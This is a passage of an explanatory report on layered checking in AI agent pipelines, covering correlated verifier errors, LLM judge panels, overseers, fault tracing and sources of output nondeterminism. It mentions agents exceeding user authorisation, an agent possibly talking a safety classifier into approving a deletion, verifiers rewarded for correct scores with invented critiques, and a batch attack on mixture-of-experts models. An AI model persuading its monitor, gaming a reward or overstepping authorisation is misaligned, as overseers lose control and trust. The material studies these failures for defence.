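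A blind spot makes reliability peak after fewer checks, even if the watcher rarely rejects correct work. Suppose the false-rejection rate is still 5%, but a tenth of wrong drafts always pass and the others pass each check 22% of the time, so that α is again 0.3. Reliability then peaks at 88.9% after four checks and falls to 85.7% after ten. After the fourth check, almost all the remaining wrong drafts are in the blind spot, so further checks mostly remove correct work.

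If the doer writes a new draft after each rejection, and the new drafts are no better than the old ones, *c* and *m* still determine what share of the drafts that finally pass is correct. Han's formula therefore does not support his claim that false rejections in this setup add time but do not reduce reliability.

### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ, a team can collect wrong drafts that its own doer produced and have the watcher judge each one twice, in separate runs at a temperature above 0. Suppose it does this with 100 drafts, and the watcher accepts 15 of them both times, 30 once and 55 never. That makes 60 acceptances in 200 verdicts, so α is 0.3, and *m* for two checks is 0.15. Rearranging the formula for two checks gives

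ρ = (*m* − α²) / (α(1 − α)) = 0.06 / 0.21 ≈ 0.29

This figure is rough because it comes from only 100 drafts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. Han tested the method on 4,000 simulated errors with a true correlation of 0.30. With two verdicts on each error, the estimate was 0.274.

A similar calculation works for two different watchers. In Song's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 in a new session missed 94 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, with 65 errors missed by both. The correlation between their misses is about 0.31, close to the value Han chose for his example. The correlation might be higher for the doer's own mistakes, for the same reasons that planted errors are easier to catch.

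Two verdicts per draft give little information about the reliability of a longer chain. If 11.4% of wrong drafts always passed and the others passed each check 21% of the time, α, ρ and the reliability after two checks would be the same as in Han's example, but reliability after five checks would be only 89.7% instead of 95.3%.

Finding a blind spot takes many more verdicts. Han simulated two watchers that differed only in how they treated the hardest tenth of errors. One always accepted these errors, and the other accepted them 97% of the time. With *p* = 0.5, the first has a ceiling of 91% and the second has none. Five verdicts per error barely distinguished the two watchers, but 50 were enough to tell them apart.

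All of Han's tests used synthetic data that he generated from his own model. They show that the estimates work if the model is right, but not that real watchers behave this way. Han writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had measured this correlation for a chain of checks on a real generator and verifier.

The theory also uses one number per draft to represent everything the checks have in common, and it treats the checks as interchangeable. This fits repeated reviews by one model better than it fits a chain of a model, a compiler and a person. Han suggests giving each draft a separate acceptance rate for each kind of check, but leaves this to later work.

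### Nine judges, two effective votes

Most evidence from real systems comes from majority voting rather than from chains in which every check must accept, but it still shows how far models are from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people.

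The study converts the average correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five are equivalent to 1.96, and no number of judges with this correlation could exceed the equivalent of 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. A simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, adjusted for item difficulty, predicted that the majority would be right on about 94%.

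Unanimous verdicts are the closest match to a chain of checks. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, we would expect about 0.02% to be wrong.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different companies and about 0.44 between judges from the same company, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the panel less diverse, raising the average correlation to 0.456.

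Some of the correlation comes from the test, because people disagree about many of these sentences. Ten people drawn at random from the annotators would count as only 5.8 effective votes. But disagreement among people cannot explain all of it, because the panel had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, which tests whether judges can choose the better of two responses, and its majority was right 92.7% of the time there. Several of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, so a builder cannot use it in the formulas for a chain of checks.

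### Programs that fail together

The same problem arose with human programmers long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a vote among the versions decides each output. The method relies on the versions failing on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

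Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed in a million random tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent.

The students made some of the same mistakes despite orders not to discuss the project, and these shared faults appeared at both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

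*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test in 429 of a million tests. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number was 115. Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. They used the circle through three points, but the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

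Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 tests, while majority votes among three programs failed on an average of 131. One very poor program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that program. If the failures had been independent, a vote among three would have failed about 0.3 times per million tests.

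*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain over a wider range of tasks: 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, votes achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

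## What does an overseer add to a watcher?

An overseer that repeats the watcher's check adds little once the remaining errors are ones that both of them miss. It can add more if it has different evidence or makes a different decision. An overseer may have four jobs, and each needs its own evidence:

| Job | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work afresh | Is the draft correct? | The task, the draft and the original sources, preferably without the watcher's verdict |
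| Judge the watcher's critique | Is the reported error real? | The draft, the exact allegation and a way to test it |
| Settle a dispute | Is the doer or the watcher right? | Both arguments, and a test or source that would prove one of them wrong |
| Accept responsibility | Should this go ahead, and who answers for it? | A record of what others checked, the cost of a mistake and the authority to refuse |

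The overseer's position in the pipeline limits what it can do. In the checkout loop, it receives only drafts that the watcher has accepted. In the example of 100 edits, it could stop the 6 wrong edits among the 82 accepted, but it would never see the 4 correct edits that the watcher rejected. To protect those correct edits, it would have to read the critique before the doer revises.

### Judging the work afresh

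An overseer that starts from the watcher's conclusion may simply agree with it. In the pilot with a worker, a verifier and a director from *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), the worker reviewed three artifacts and reported 15 problems. The verifier read each finding along with the worker's reasoning and confirmed all 15, and the director then accepted them all. The F1 score stayed at 0.329, the same as for the worker alone.

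Song blames sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the input claims, but the pilot is too small to establish this. It also used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, for all three roles, and no verifier judged the artifacts without seeing the findings first. An F1 of 0.329 means only about five of the 15 findings matched an error Song had planted. Some of the other ten may have been genuine flaws, which a good verifier should confirm. Song's report has not been peer reviewed.

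Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an overseer model, called a classifier, that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of the agent's tools. Anthropic also hides the agent's own prose, because the agent might otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion earlier.

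When Anthropic put the prose and tool output back, the classifier did worse on a test set of 52 actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The set is small, and because Anthropic restored both kinds of text together, the test does not isolate the effect of the explanations. But if the text is hidden and the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

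### Tracing a fault through six reports

Arslan uses a simulated supply chain to test an overseer on the harder task of finding the step where a fault began. This is difficult even with good records. Arslan cites Zhang and colleagues (2025), who collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time, but the decisive step only 14.2%.

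In Arslan's chain, six agents certify the raw material, manufacture the product, inspect it, ship it, receive it at a distributor and receive it at a shop. Each agent completes its step and files a report. Arslan inserted one defect, equally often at each of the first five steps. The defect was either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record.

An agent that noticed a problem could include its own conclusion in the report, such as "Suspected origin: step 1". Arslan gave the auditor model, Qwen3-30B, three versions of the evidence: the full reports, the reports without that clause, and the raw documentation. The table gives the share of cases in which the auditor named the right step.

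| Model used for the agents | Did any agent name the true origin? | Full reports | Reports without the clause | Raw documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The 4.1% in the first row is far worse than guessing. A random choice among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time, and always naming step 5 would have been right in 31% of these cases. The reports therefore steered the auditor towards wrong answers, rather than only leaving it short of information. GPT-4.1 mini made this worse by blaming step 1 for missing records 95% of the time, regardless of where the fault had begun.

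Deleting the clause left every observation in the reports unchanged, so the stated conclusion caused much of the damage. It was not the only cause, because the auditor still did better with the raw documentation (60.3%) than with the shortened reports (45.2%).

Arslan also ran the chain without any defect and told the auditor that there might not be one. In 7,996 runs where no agent had reported a problem, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor often passed it on, blaming an innocent party in 34.4% of the runs with GPT-4.1 mini and 62.6% of those with Claude Haiku 4.5.

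The wording of the auditor's instructions also mattered. An earlier prompt stated that a defect existed, and the auditor accepted that claim in 62.3% and 83.3% of the defect-free runs in which every agent had been silent. Arslan drew no conclusions about the auditor from those runs, but they are a reason to ask whether a defect exists before asking which agent caused it.

### When to hide the agents' suspicions

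Deleting the clause helps when the agents' suspicions are wrong and hurts when they are right. Arslan writes the net effect on accuracy as

Δ = P(wrong)·Δ_wrong + P(correct)·Δ_correct

P(wrong) is the share of cases in which no agent named the true origin, and P(correct) is the share in which at least one did. Δ_wrong and Δ_correct are the changes in accuracy within those two groups.

With GPT-4.1 mini, no agent named the true origin in about 60% of cases, so the formula gives a gain of about 19 percentage points (0.60 × 41.2 − 0.40 × 14.7). With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share was about 27%, and the gain is less than 1 point (0.27 × 26.7 − 0.73 × 9.0). Setting Δ to zero shows that, for both models, deleting the clause helps only if all the agents miss the true origin in more than about a quarter of cases.

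In Arslan's overall figures, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose from 26.0% to 35.5%, about half the gain that the formula gives, so these averages apparently cover a different set of cases from the two groups in the table. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose only from 63.2% to 63.5%, as the formula predicts.

Stronger auditors had the same weakness when Arslan repeated the comparison with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on about 200 cases in each group. When the agents' suspicions were wrong, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39.0 percentage points. On the reports by GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5's accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 28.1%, less than the much smaller Qwen model's had.

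The harm from deleting the clause depended on the setting. In a second simulation, six vendors handled successive steps of a software release. Deleting the clause raised accuracy by 47.7 and 61.1 points when the agents were wrong. When they were right, accuracy changed by −1.7 and +4.0 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Arslan thinks this is because the software records contained enough other evidence for the auditor to find the fault without help.

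A builder would therefore need to measure all the terms of the formula on past faults with known origins. Arslan also suggests storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so the pipeline can hide the conclusions from the auditor but still show them to others who find them useful.

### What Arslan planned in advance

Arslan designed the experiment to test something else. He registered a prediction that whether instructions described the duty to report problems as shared or individual would make a bigger difference when more companies divided the six steps among themselves, and that this increase would be larger than for similar wording about documentation. The data from 345,600 requests per model did not support this. The estimated effect was 1.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 5.2) and −1.3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 (−4.1 to 1.5).

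Arslan had also planned to compare an auditor with limited information to one with full information, but only descriptively. The auditor with limited information was meant to read the messages passed between agents. The finished system had no such messages, so he used the filed reports instead, which contain the agents' conclusions. This change may have contributed to the low accuracy, so he gives more weight to the deletion of the single clause.

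The deletion, the split by whether an agent had named the true origin, and the main runs without a defect were all exploratory. Researchers who explore data in many ways will find some striking patterns by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an effect of 41 points in thousands of cases. Arslan also fixed the plans for the stronger auditors and the software setting before he collected those data. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to real pipelines, since both settings are simulations by one researcher.

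### Judging the watcher's critique

Mathematics provides the best case for a third layer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it. A complete proof scores 1, a sound proof with small gaps 0.5 and a fatally flawed one 0. Experts had scored the training proofs, and the verifier earned a reward of

1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

where *s*′ is the verifier's score and *s* is the expert's.

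This reward doesn't depend on the list of problems. If a proof deserves a 0, a verifier could miss the real error, report one that doesn't exist, give a score of 0 and still receive the full reward. Training could therefore produce a verifier that gives correct scores but lists made-up problems.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues asked experts to grade the verifier's critiques, then used the grades to train a meta-verifier that judges whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so the verifier received no reward for a critique graded 0, even if the score was right. On proofs held back for validation, the average critique grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores remained as accurate as before.

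The meta-verifier gave those grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to grade highly, rather than from better critiques. Grades from experts who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

Correct verdicts with bad reasons are common in other models too. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested models on 888 expert-annotated proofs. At its highest effort setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.1% when the researchers also required a sound explanation. The average drop across all the models was 12.3 percentage points. In a pipeline, a correct rejection with a bad explanation stops the flawed draft but points the doer to the wrong problem.

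### Why an allegation may be easier to check

Checking an allegation is easier than approving a draft, because the reviewer only has to look where the allegation points rather than consider every place where the draft could be wrong. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a "witness", which is evidence that lets someone else evaluate the claim, such as a counterexample or a failing test. For example, if a watcher writes that an order for two books no longer includes the delivery charge, the overseer can place that order and look at the bill, although no single order could prove that the edit has no faults.

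Shao and colleagues used this difference to label new proofs without human help. They ran the verifier several times on each proof to find more possible errors. They then ran several meta-verifications on each critique and kept it only if a majority confirmed the problem. If enough of the critiques that gave a proof its lowest score were kept, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, they labeled the proof correct. They sent unclear cases to experts or dropped them from the dataset.

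This arrangement uses repeated verification to raise recall and meta-verification to remove the extra false alarms. Recall is still limited by what the verifier can find, because a meta-verifier only examines errors that a verifier has reported. A wrong proof would still count as correct if every verification missed its errors.

In *CAPE*, Ball (2025) describes a similar filter in a training method from the company Superficial Labs. The meta-verifier scores each reported problem separately, and the system discards those that score too low. According to Ball, verifiers invented problems 19% of the time without this step and 4% of the time with it. He gives no sample size with these figures. He also doesn't say there how many real problems the filter discarded, so the net benefit is uncertain.

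A specific allegation is easier to check only if the overseer has something to check it against. Kong and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b an expert's analysis of each proof and used it to grade the explanations in their benchmark. Its grades agreed with those of human experts 96.7% of the time. When the same model had to verify the proofs without an expert's analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. The two tasks differ, but the gap suggests how much the model benefited from the analysis, which a live overseer rarely has.

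This may also explain why Arslan's auditor did so badly with specific allegations. Shao's meta-verifier had the complete proof and had learned from experts' grades, while Arslan's auditor had little besides the reports. Arslan's auditor also had to name a culprit instead of deciding whether one accusation was true, so it could reject the agents' suspicion only by finding a better answer itself.

Two models can also agree on an error that isn't there. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audits a medical question-answering pipeline in which a verifier checked each claim and a correction step rewrote the refuted ones. Fewer than half of the refuted claims were real hallucinations, and the corrections introduced a third of the errors in the final answers. In 113 cases, a second verifier also refuted a claim that the first had wrongly refuted.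 The pipeline was still worth having. By the audit's count, the first answers contained 284 real hallucinations, and 32 of the final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error.

### Settling a dispute

When a doer keeps its answer despite a watcher's rejection, something has to decide between the two. Tanveer's experiment shows why a fixed rule is risky. After self-review, an overseer that always sided with the doer would have been right in 15 of the 24 disputes. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, there were only four disputes, and the same rule would have been wrong in three.

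The better default therefore depends on the pair of models, and an overseer is useful only if it beats that default. A third model that only reads both arguments adds another opinion but no new evidence. It is more informative to run a test for which the doer and watcher predict different results. For example, if the doer says its edit keeps the delivery charge and the watcher disagrees, a trial order shows which of them is right.

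Some disputes have no such test because the task itself is unclear. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* treats the claim that a question is ambiguous or contradictory as a separate kind of critique. If the doer and the watcher disagree about whether an empty basket should show a delivery charge, the answer may not be in the code or the bug report, in which case the shop's owner has to decide.

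### How carefully do people sign off?

A model can recommend a release, but only a person or an organisation can be held accountable for the consequences. A person's approval makes the work safer only if that person has enough time and evidence to find a mistake, and the authority to stop the work. Gas Town brings in its human Overseer mostly for exceptions, while many coding tools ask the user to approve each risky command.

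Claude Code users approve 93% of these requests according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates do not prove that people are careless.

In one experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

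These testers would have added little as a second check. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' decisions had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

This is a company's study of its own product, published to support a change that makes the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. The classifier also did worse on the 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

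The experiment measured what happens when people approve many requests in a row. It did not measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's judgment, because the testers saw a command but no verdict from a watcher. An overseer who knows that a watcher has already accepted the work might be even less careful. Measuring that effect would require comparing people who see the verdict with people who don't.

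The number of decisions also matters. According to Anthropic, a developer can face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, each requiring a security decision. Spending 30 seconds on each of 200 requests would take 100 minutes. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The two rates are not directly comparable, because people may reject a plan when they prefer another approach. Still, the difference is consistent with people paying more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

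A good watcher can make the overseer's job harder by making mistakes rarer among the edits it accepts. In the example of 100 edits, a person who reviews the 82 accepted ones sees about 13 correct edits for every wrong one. If the watcher had a recall of 0.95, the ratio would be 76 to 1, and the person would have even less reason to expect a mistake. Anthropic's system requires human approval less often because the classifier handles routine actions. It returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

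### Two people for one identification

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches a face in security footage to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

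This obligation does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates that law to 27 July. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities' procedures.

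Requiring the two people to check separately guards against one simply endorsing the other's decision, but the same blurred image can still mislead both.

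## Why does the same pipeline give different outputs on the same input?

Two runs on the same bug report can differ because random sampling and rounding errors make a model reply differently to the same text. They can also differ because tools, clocks, model updates and the timing of other agents change the text the model receives in the second run.

### Sampling on purpose

Suppose a watcher has written its reasons and is about to write its verdict. At temperature 1, the next token has a 60% chance of being "accept", a 30% chance of being "reject" and a 10% chance of being "unsure". The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes "accept" if the number is below 0.6, "reject" if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and "unsure" if it is higher. If the draw is 0.35 on one run and 0.72 on the next, the watcher accepts the draft the first time and rejects the same draft the second time, even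 though the software is working as designed.

If three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, two draws give the same token only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, and two draws agree 65% of the time. Longer replies are more likely to differ. Even if the most probable token has a 99% chance at each of 300 positions, a run has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of picking it every time.

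Some developers fix the seed, the number from which the program generates its random draws, so that every run uses the same draws. This repeats the reply only if the probabilities are also the same. If the probability of "accept" falls from 60.0% to 59.8%, a draw of 0.599 that used to produce "accept" now produces "reject".

At temperature 0 there is no draw, so any remaining variation has to come from the probabilities themselves.

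### Sums that depend on their order

Computers round most fractions. In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer must round anything in between to one of the two. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders:

- 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
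- 0.0016 + 1 = 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds down to 1 again.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these numbers. FP32 makes such differences smaller and rarer but does not remove them. For example, the order still affects the last digits of the total when adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

The more numbers there are to add, the more totals different orders of addition can produce. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact total is zero. Every layer of a language model calculates sums with thousands of terms.

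### Why the order changes

A common explanation is that the order of additions changes because a graphics chip (GPU) splits its work over many cores, and whichever core finishes first adds its part first. Willison (2025) wrote that he had believed this. Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order to the scheduling of parallel threads, and Horace He quotes their sentence as an example of the belief.

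As a counterexample, Horace He repeated a single matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with the same data. Every result was identical down to the last bit, even though the GPU works in parallel and rounds its numbers. Some GPU programs add partial sums in the order they arrive, but He writes that running a language model usually involves none of these programs.

The batch changes from one run to the next. A server processes requests from several users together because a GPU is more efficient when it has many to work on. When the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum across several cores and combine the parts at the end. Splitting a sum groups its terms differently, which changes the rounding.

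The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. If all the users sent the same requests again and the server grouped them in the same way, everyone would get the same replies, but a user who repeats only their own request may get a different reply.

A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on how many others share its batch. The standard software is not batch-invariant on either CPUs or GPUs. Servers also sometimes process a long prompt in pieces, so the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones must give the same result wherever the prompt is split.

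To test the explanation, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When He replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, which run more slowly, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new calculations still ran on parallel hardware and still rounded their numbers, so parallel hardware and rounding are not enough to cause the variation.

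That result came from one prompt and one model, but other researchers have also isolated the effect of the batch. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs at temperature 0 on the same GPU, where only the mix of requests in the batch varied. The texts differed in 0 to 25% of the comparisons, depending on the model and test.

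### How a rounding difference changes a word

At temperature 0, a rounding difference changes the reply only if it reverses the order of the two most probable tokens. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and "have" had 43.91%. In another run, "know" had 46.64% and "have" had 46.65%, so the model wrote "have".

Close calls like this are rare at any one position but common over a whole text. Cooper and colleagues examined 2.6 million positions and found that at about 1% of them, the most probable token was at most about 10% more likely than the runner-up. Moving the model to a different type of GPU typically changed the ratio between the two by 6 to 7%. Together these figures imply that roughly 0.3% of tokens flip. If each token flips with probability *q*, the chance that a text of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

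1 − (1 − *q*)^*L*

With *q* = 0.003 and 300 tokens, this is about 59%. Cooper and colleagues used a more detailed version of this calculation, which typically predicted about 1.5 times as many changed texts as they measured. Across three types of GPU, between 31% and 100% of problems produced at least two different texts, depending on the model and test. Outputs from a service that uses several types of chip could therefore vary more than He's test suggests.

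Higher precision makes these flips much rarer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 settings, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One model that reasons at length before answering produced different texts across the settings for over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test when run in BF16, but for only 2.2% in the higher-precision FP32.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured variation in token probabilities rather than in the tokens chosen. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside other randomly chosen prompts, using four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and four types of chip. About 90% of the recorded probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, mostly because they were for tokens the model was almost certain not to pick. The variation was largest for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, and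 very small near 0 and 1.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. With only two possible tokens, the probability of the first is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*z*₁ − *z*₂)))

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are their scores. A small change δ in the difference between the scores moves *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)·δ. If δ is 0.06, a probability of 50% moves by 1.5 percentage points, but one of 99% moves by only 0.06 points. Fu, Martínez and colleagues confirmed that the scores varied about equally at all levels of probability.

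The effect of rounding on the text depends on the temperature. At temperature 0, a token that falls from 70% to 68% is still chosen if the runner-up has 30%, so rounding changes the choice only when tokens are nearly tied. Above temperature 0, every shift slightly changes the chance of picking that token. Rounding therefore hardly affects a watcher's verdict when the model is almost certain of it, provided that its reasons have not already changed.

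The two studies had opposite results for batch size, but they measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs and found more variation with smaller batches. Fu, Martínez and colleagues changed the other prompts in the batch on a single GPU and found more variation with larger batches. Neither result supports a general rule that small batches are safer.

### Experts that nearly tie

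Many large models are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few it scores highest. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of software for training models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one calculation and to experts 2 and 8 in another. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks, and because each expert performs a different calculation, the difference can become large inside the model before it picks a token.

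In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the same texts through one model using two programs, one built for generating text and one for training. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. When the second program reused the first one's routing decisions, the gap between the two programs' token probabilities fell by half, almost to the level of a model without experts. Two runs on one server use the same program, so the difference between them is probably smaller.

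The model in He's test is also a mixture-of-experts model, and batch-invariant calculations made its replies identical, so routing could at most have amplified rounding differences in that test.

Routing can also cause variation without any rounding, if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch. *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes such limits, which drop excess tokens either at random or by their order in the batch. One user's tokens can then take the places that another user's would have filled. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) used this to attack a model in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*. When they filled a batch with seven specially chosen texts, the model's most probable answer to "1+1=" changed from 2 to 1. They had added a very low limit to a model that normally has none, so the attack shows that the effect is possible but not how often it occurs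 in commercial services.

### When the input only looks the same

So far, the model has received the same text both times. In a pipeline of agents, the text often differs between runs, even if the user submits the same bug report.

A change of date alone can change a model's output. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different replies on different GPUs, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no difference. They had to keep the date constant to avoid mistaking its effect for a hardware difference.

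Other changes come from outside the pipeline. A search engine may return different pages, or a colleague may edit a file between runs. A provider may also replace the model without changing its name. Fu, Martínez and colleagues cite research on detecting providers that substitute a cheaper or less precise version. To users, such a replacement can look like ordinary variation, but the replies do not return to their old pattern.

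Time limits turn small delays into different results. If a test suite takes 58 seconds on a quiet machine and 63 seconds on a busy one, a 60-second timeout makes the same edit pass on one run and fail on the next. Rate limits, such as the one that caused Tanveer to lose some of his reviews, have a similar effect, because whether a call exceeds the limit depends on what else the account is sending at that moment.

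Agents that work in parallel also add variation, because they may finish in a different order each time. If three watchers review an edit at once and the program lists their critiques as they arrive, the text the doer reads can change from run to run. If the program acts on the first verdict it receives, the result depends on which watcher finishes first. When two doers edit the same file, the second to finish has to fit its changes around the first one's.

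Temperature 0 and batch-invariant calculations can't prevent any of this, because the model is responding to different information.

### One token through three roles

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded how far a small difference can spread. They twice asked a coding agent using Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 to change how Paginator, part of the web framework Django, goes through the pages of a long list.

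The first 93 tokens of the agent's reasoning were identical in both runs. The next words were "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and found the right place to look, but inserted the new code at the wrong point and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

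Such early splits were typical. With the same model and agent software, two runs first differed at a median of token 32 at temperature 0, compared with token 9 at the model's recommended temperature of 0.6.

The researchers attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference at token 94. That is plausible, but the runs could have diverged again at many later points, and the evidence is a single pair chosen as an illustration. A stronger test would continue each version several times from token 94 and compare how often each succeeds.

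Their agent worked without a watcher or overseer. In the checkout pipeline, a similar split could affect all three roles:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doer's reasoning | "Let me open the basket file" | "Let me search for the basket total" |
| Tool call | Opens one file | Searches the whole project |
| Draft | Fixes the crash but drops the delivery charge | Fixes the crash and keeps the charge |
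| Watcher | Rejects the draft and reports the missing charge | Accepts the draft |
| Revision | Restores the charge, but also bills it for an empty basket | Not needed |
| Watcher's second review | Accepts the revision | Not needed |
| Overseer | Refuses the edit | Approves the edit |

In this example, the watcher and overseer may be completely consistent. Their decisions differ because they receive different work.

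### When a later stage absorbs a difference

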